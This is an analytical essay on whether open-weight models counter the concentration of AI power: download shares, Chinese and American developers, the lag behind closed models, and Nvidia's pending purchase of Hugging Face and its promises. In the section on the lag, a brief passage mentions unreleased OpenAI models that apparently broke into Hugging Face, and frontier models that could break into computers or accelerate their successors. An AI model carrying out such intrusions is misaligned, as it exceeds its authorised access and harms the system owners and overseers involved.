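This mattered during the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's strongest models. Evans (2026) concluded in *5 July 2026* that access to the best American models now depends on which officials have influence with the president in a given week. Delangue said on Equity that the risk of the government shutting down a model is a reason to own one.

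The option also helps customers who never use it. In the example above, a company with 20 billion tokens a month pays a closed lab $100,000 and could run its own model for $40,000. To keep that customer on price alone, the lab would have to charge $2 per million tokens instead of $5. A smaller customer could threaten to switch to a host. Either way, the lab has less power to dictate terms, even if the number of labs stays the same.

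Dependence on a supplier is harder to escape with hardware. Hugging Face's spring report found that most open models on its platform are optimised for Nvidia's chips, though support for AMD is growing and Chinese developers increasingly support chips made in China. Still, a chipmaker has less control over its customers than an API provider does. Nvidia can charge a lot for new chips, but it doesn't read the requests that run on chips it has already sold or decide which requests to refuse.

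A customer who leaves a supplier and keeps its model has only that version. Researchers cited by Hugging Face found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, because a better one soon replaces it. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing models, everyone who builds on them would still have their copies, but those copies would grow steadily more out of date. The freedom to leave depends on a few well-funded developers continuing to give their models away, which they do for commercial or national reasons that could change.

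Widder, Whittaker and West are right that open weights don't break up control of chips, clouds and data. But they compare open models with an industry in which nobody has that control. Customers today have to choose between an open model and a closed one, and the open model gives them more independence.

### Who makes the models people download?

The best measurements come from a study by Longpre and colleagues. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face. They used the platform's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted one download per user per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, and the remaining models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Automated software keeps fetching old models when nobody is really using them, so for their main comparisons the researchers counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

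The researchers found that power over open models did spread for a while. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of people began publishing their own variations, and the share of developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than half. This holds even when an adapted model is credited to the developer of the original. But concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together drew 14% of recent downloads.

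Openness in the strict sense also declined. Models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so many of the new builders are building on models they can't fully inspect.

According to Hugging Face's spring report, just 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. This is almost certainly a misreading of the study by Longpre and colleagues, which gives the same percentage for the 2,875 models that reached the top 200 in any of 265 weeks. The study's figure implies less concentration, but 2,875 is still only about one in 650 of the models on the platform.

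The Chinese share of downloads varies even more with the method. Delangue usually cites 41%, from the spring report. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period for that figure as February 2025 to February 2026 and the United States' share as 36.5%. Longpre and colleagues found 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States in the year to August 2025, but The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* includes a table from the same project with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%.

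Part of the difference must come from what counts as a download, because the table in The Decoder has 2.7 billion Chinese downloads in 2025, more than the 2.2 billion that the paper counts for all countries over five years. Another part probably comes from who gets the credit. Unaffiliated users and international online groups make up 58% of recent downloads in the paper but 21% in the table, as one would expect if the table credits many of their adapted models to the companies that made the originals. *The ATOM Report* (2026) avoids some of this by following about 1,500 main models, and counts 1.15 billion downloads for China by March 2026 against 723 million for the United States. China is ahead in all these counts, but its share varies widely.

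Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and runs from near 0 for a very dispersed market to 1 for a monopoly. If a platform has 1,000 equally used models, each from a different uploader, then each uploader's share is 0.001 and the index is also 0.001. But if 700 of those models derive from one base model and 300 from another, the index counted by base model is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. American competition authorities regard anything above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

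Something like this is happening with Qwen. Hugging Face's August report counted 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format that helps people run models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had uploaded only 54 of them. In the year to August 2025, the most downloaded "developer" in the study by Longpre and colleagues was lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models, with 16.4% of downloads. This work is useful and helps decide which models ordinary users can run, but converting one company's models doesn't create new independent sources of AI.

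Both ways of counting have some merit. The count by uploader better shows who can adapt a model and put it to a new use. The base model's developer can't take the model back from these uploaders, so it has much less power than a closed lab with the same number of customers. But by choosing the training data, the developer still determines many of the facts, gaps and opinions that the adapted models inherit.

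Delangue worried about this before Chinese models took the lead. In a French podcast, he warned that they would not discuss some subjects, as reported in ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*. In a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese falsehoods 60% of the time, according to The Decoder. With open weights, users can at least try to train out such biases, though only the ones they know to look for. The search company Perplexity, for example, released an uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

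By 2026 Delangue had shifted his emphasis to American dependence on Chinese models. He told Pomel that hundreds of American companies were quietly building on them, and cited the coding company Cursor as one that had said so publicly. According to The AI Wire, most large American open models in 2026 were also built on Chinese ones. China's developers compete with one another, so a Chinese lead doesn't put one company in control. But they all answer to one government, which could tell them to stop publishing just as Washington told Anthropic to restrict Fable. Delangue wants more American open models for this reason, and his argument about concentration requires them, because without them users would only move from depending on a few companies in California to depending on a few in China.

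### How far behind are open models?

Leaving a closed lab is easier if the open alternative is nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. It compares when open and closed models first reached the same level on standard tests. In October 2025, using a broader set of tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The latest estimate, cited by Latent Space in June 2026, is four months. So the gap has narrowed a good deal since 2024, as Delangue says, but it doesn't seem to have kept shrinking over the past year.

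Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, doubts that open models will catch up with closed ones soon, if ever. When Turing Post put this to Delangue, he replied that a cheaper, private model could be the better choice even if it was less accurate. He is probably right for most work. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (another word for weights) account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Downloads understate the use of large models, since a host can serve thousands of customers from one copy, but many people clearly have jobs that a small model does well enough.

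A lag of a few months matters more for power than for office work. If the strongest models can find new ways to break into computers or speed up the design of their successors, the lab that has them first can act before anyone else can respond. The published estimates also measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, so the gap between what the public can download and what a lab can use internally is longer than four months, and outsiders cannot measure it.

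## Does selling Hugging Face to Nvidia contradict his warning?

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Delangue had spent more than three years warning that a few companies would control AI, and he was now selling the main platform for open models to the company that dominates the AI chip market.

### The terms

Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's stockholders about $11.9 billion in cash and set aside up to $1 billion in equity to retain staff, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Delangue and his co-founders will join Nvidia with the rest of the team. As a founder, he presumably stands to make a lot of money from the sale, so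 his arguments for it need the same scrutiny as the labs' arguments for secrecy.

The price is nearly three times Hugging Face's 2023 valuation. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala puts the company's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. Nvidia is buying the place where developers choose their models, since subscriptions could hardly justify that price.

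Nvidia already held a stake from the 2023 funding round. Its rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm did too, so they will receive some of the purchase money (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). In 2025, according to the Financial Times, Nvidia offered to invest another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. The founders reportedly refused because this would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to keep the platform independent. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that Delangue did not confirm the offer and said that coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

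If the story is true, it is awkward for Delangue. A $500 million investment at that valuation would have bought about 7% of the company. The founders would have decided that selling that much threatened their independence, then sold the whole company to Nvidia a year later.

### Why he says he sold

Delangue told reporters that Hugging Face had turned down many offers over the years, but that "this summer the planets aligned". That morning, in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), he said open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility". The Stack also quotes him as asking for "more compute". He saw two paths for the industry, one where everybody outsources their AI to a few proprietary APIs and one where people own and build it themselves, and he wanted to "double down" on the second. noze's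 *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* quotes his X post from the same day, which described the deal as "our intention to join forces".

Hugging Face plausibly needed money, since it stores millions of models and lets most people download them free. But The Stack reports that the company had raised $395 million in total, and if the Financial Times is right, the founders had recently refused a single investment larger than that. Delangue did not explain on CNBC why he now needed an owner rather than an investor.

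Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that Delangue had approached him. Huang's first reaction was that he would rather see Hugging Face continue on its own, "but there are other bidders", and it took $12.9 billion to win. Delangue confirmed that he went to Huang first and would not name the other bidders. Deutscher mentions reports that Salesforce had tried to buy the company. Once a sale was under way, the likely alternative to Nvidia was another large company. That is a reason to prefer Nvidia to the other bidders, but it does not justify selling, and Delangue opened the discussion himself.

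As evidence that the two companies want the same thing, he cites "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter from July 2026 that Huang co-wrote and shared in his first post on X. Its signers argued that open models improve security, spread innovation and let countries control their own AI. More than 20 organisations signed at first, and Nvidia later counted over 200. Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed as well as Hugging Face, so signing the letter doesn't single Nvidia out as the right owner.

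Huang's other remarks on CNBC fit the idea of a shared mission less well. "I recommend that people use closed models as much as they can," he said, because they are very good and ready to use. Nvidia sells chips for both open and closed models, and Huang expects the two to grow together, whereas Delangue presents them as rivals.

### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia made its commitments in the securities filing and in a company blog post, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), which Huang wrote under his own name. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) compares the filing with Huang's public statements and finds three commitments in the filing. The last column below gives the most realistic way to hold Nvidia to each one.

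| Commitment | Blog post | Filing | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform stays open to the whole AI ecosystem | Yes | Yes | Hardly anyone, because it is too vague to test |
| Developers can go on sharing and downloading the models they choose | Yes | Yes | A consumer protection agency, if Nvidia deceived users |
| Rival chips stay supported | Yes | Yes | Competition authorities, as a condition of approval |
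| Developers choose their own cloud | Yes | Not among the three | Competition authorities, as a condition of approval |
| Nobody has to use Nvidia's chips | Yes | No | Competition authorities, as a condition of approval |

Neither document gives developers or rival chipmakers, who have the most reason to complain, a contract to sue on. The filing looks stronger for investors, because they or the regulator can sue a company that misleads them in one. But the law generally punishes only statements that were misleading when the company made them, so if Nvidia means its promise today and changes its mind in 2029, it has probably not committed fraud. An investor would also need to have lost money, and favouring Nvidia's own chips might well push the shares up.

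Competition authorities have more power, because Nvidia needs their approval. According to noze, they typically ask for interoperability and equal access when a company wants to buy a business that its rivals depend on. The promises about chips and clouds are voluntary for now, but they could easily become conditions of that kind, with penalties for breaking them.

Nvidia's promises also depend on what governments allow. In the same filing, it warned investors that governments might restrict open-source models, which would affect the platform. Washington's order on Claude Fable 5 in June makes this more than a routine legal disclaimer.

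### What the promises leave out

Nvidia could keep every one of these promises and still favour itself, because none of them covers ranking or defaults. A developer who searches Hugging Face for a speech recognition model gets a ranked list, and few people read far down one. Someone has to decide which model comes first, which cloud or hosting company the site suggests, and which chips the instructions cover best. Nvidia will run the platform while also being its largest supplier of models, with more than 500 published there.

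The commitments don't cover data about users either. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Deutscher that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did, and could design its chips accordingly. Gartner's *NVIDIA’s Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026) advises companies to plan for their download data to become Nvidia's asset.

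Eric Hartford, who makes an open model called Dolphin, argues that Nvidia's ownership will give Hugging Face an incentive to disfavour Nvidia's competitors in its software. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a library that many developers use to load and run models, and Hartford calls it "the gatekeeper for model releases". He told Forlini that Hugging Face has always leaned towards Nvidia because most of its users do, which he considers natural. He attributes the new incentive to "the dynamics of ownership" rather than a conspiracy.

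The terms of the sale make his argument more concrete. The retention plan pays employees in equity, so the engineers who decide how soon a new model runs well on AMD's chips will have a stake in Nvidia's share price. Even if they are scrupulous, they will always have more work than time, and a small bias in what they do first, repeated over thousands of releases, could matter more than an outright ban that everybody would notice.

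The Register, a technology news site, went further and called on regulators to block the deal. 虎嗅网's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026) retells in Chinese The Register's argument that nobody would let a carmaker buy the main fuel distributor or the main system for training mechanics, and that Nvidia is in effect buying both. Nvidia already has the chips, the CUDA software that programs them, and tools for running models. Adding Hugging Face would extend its control from the hardware to the platform where developers choose models, and that platform would lose its neutrality.

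The comparison with fuel is only partly right, because anyone can copy an open model and, if its licence allows, offer it from another site. The point about mechanics is better. Many developers learn from Hugging Face's documentation how to run models, and they will tend to buy the hardware they learned on.

### Could users simply leave?

Delangue answers fears that Hugging Face will favor Nvidia by pointing out that it publishes nearly all of its code. "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it," he told reporters, meaning they can copy the code and develop their own version. Kerravala considers the threat of forking stronger than any promise, because Nvidia has paid nearly $13 billion for trust and reach and would lose both if it abused them.

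Leaving Hugging Face is technically easy. Its software downloads models from the company's own site by default, but noze points out that a user can switch to another site by changing one setting. Somebody would still have to pay to store and serve the models there, and a copy of the weights may not include the instructions for running them or the adapted versions that other people have published. Moving the code also wouldn't by itself bring over the millions of developers who visit the original site and whom model makers want to reach.

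The threat is also small next to Nvidia's other interests. Kerravala puts Nvidia's market value at $5.4 trillion, so the $13 billion purchase price is about 0.24% of it. If favouring its own chips protected a quarter of one percent of that value, Nvidia could ruin Hugging Face and still break even. It probably wouldn't be so reckless, because it benefits when open models thrive, and because regulators are watching. But the fear of losing $13 billion restrains Nvidia much less than it would restrain an independent Hugging Face.

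Kerravala suggests watching whether the documentation still treats rival chips equally and whether Hugging Face's team keeps the right to set the platform's rules. The tests noze proposes are more technical, such as checking whether the setting for other sites still works. They would detect Nvidia blocking a competitor but not a change in search rankings. Outsiders could detect that change by comparing the results of the same searches before and after the sale. They could also count how many days a new model takes to run well on each company's chips.

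### The Justice Department and Huang's departure

On 28 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

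The questions are part of a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials asked whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's account of the Reuters report. If they found that it had, the promise never to require Nvidia's chips on Hugging Face would be harder to believe. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, though, and *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that by 29 October the department had announced no challenge and no "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review. European regulators may also look at the deal, since about half of Hugging Face's staff work in Paris, as Euronews (2026) reported.

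In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Nvidia's direct competitors built their chips from Arm's designs, but they don't need Hugging Face to make chips. The case against this purchase depends on harm to those competitors' access to customers, which is harder to prove.

Then, on 11 November, Huang resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect. Nvidia gave no reason in its filing. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA replaces Jensen Huang as export scrutiny mounts*, connects his exit with questions about export controls and a board investigation into national security concerns. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over while the board looked for a successor. Delangue called it a sad day (Begeek, *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia*, 2026) and reaffirmed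 his commitment to open-source AI (Le Monde Informatique, *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*, 2026). The purchase was still pending in mid-November.

Inside the Suits notes that three of the commitments still appear in the company's filing, and treats the promise about Nvidia's chips as Huang's own. That is slightly too harsh on Nvidia, because the company also published the promise on its corporate blog. But a chief executive who breaks a personal promise loses some reputation, while a successor who never made it can drop it with less damage, perhaps by announcing a new strategy. Delangue's plan to run a neutral platform inside Nvidia has the same weakness, because after the sale Nvidia will be able to overrule or replace him.

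Delangue could have asked for firmer safeguards. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation whose board includes several competing companies. Hugging Face could in principle have placed Transformers, or the rules for ranking and removing models, under a similar foundation before the sale. A court order or a condition of approval would also bind whoever runs Nvidia next.

Delangue argued to TIME that a profit-seeking company needs outside checks whatever its intentions, and that argument applies to Nvidia too. He cites the "alignment" of Hugging Face's and Nvidia's missions, but he wouldn't accept that kind of assurance from OpenAI.

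### Chips, distribution and models

On the press call, Delangue answered the charge of inconsistency. He said power in AI was concentrating in proprietary APIs, whereas a hub for open models is "structurally, by definition, a de-concentration platform". This fairly describes what the hub distributes, but the charge is about who owns it. An app store also carries the work of many thousands of independent developers, and its owner still has power over all of them. Hugging Face's owner would have less power, because users can keep the models they have downloaded and get them elsewhere.

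His standard gives different results at different levels of the industry. The sale alone doesn't change Nvidia's share of the chip market, but in June he said he feared the concentration of "economic wealth" as well as power. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) includes a note from an investor who argues that if more competition made models and cloud computing cheaper, more of the industry's value would go to chips, and Nvidia would benefit most. Delangue's success against the labs could then move wealth from several large companies to Nvidia, which is larger.

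The sale clearly fails his test on distribution. Hugging Face was already the dominant hub, but its investors included several competing chipmakers, and none of them controlled it. Nvidia, one of those investors, will soon control it.

The sale could be good for open models. Nvidia could pay for better security checks and easier ways to run them, which would help Delangue towards his goal of 100 million AI builders. But the sale would also strengthen Widder, Whittaker and West's objection that open models still depend on a few companies' infrastructure.

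The best argument for the sale is that Nvidia profits from open models. OpenAI and other large customers are designing their own chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, so it wants many smaller customers who can't do that, and open models create them. Huang told CNBC that cloud companies account for only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the rest. Jon Peddie Research says Nvidia doesn't have to win the contest between models and "benefits simply if nobody else does". Nvidia can therefore afford to support open models for years without charging for them, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do with their best models and Hugging Face could not do on $150 million a year. Anyone who thinks a few closed labs are the main danger should want them to face a competitor with that much money and a lasting reason to spend it on open models.

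The best argument against it also starts from Nvidia's self-interest. Nvidia benefits from having many models but not many chipmakers, and Hugging Face is one of the few places where AMD or a new entrant can reach developers before they have chosen their hardware. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya said the purchase would give Nvidia "control of the town square", according to w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face*. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it profits from the closed labs too and has little reason to want them seriously weakened. After the sale, a company that left a closed lab for an open model would find that model on Nvidia's platform and probably run it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia might have made the model too.
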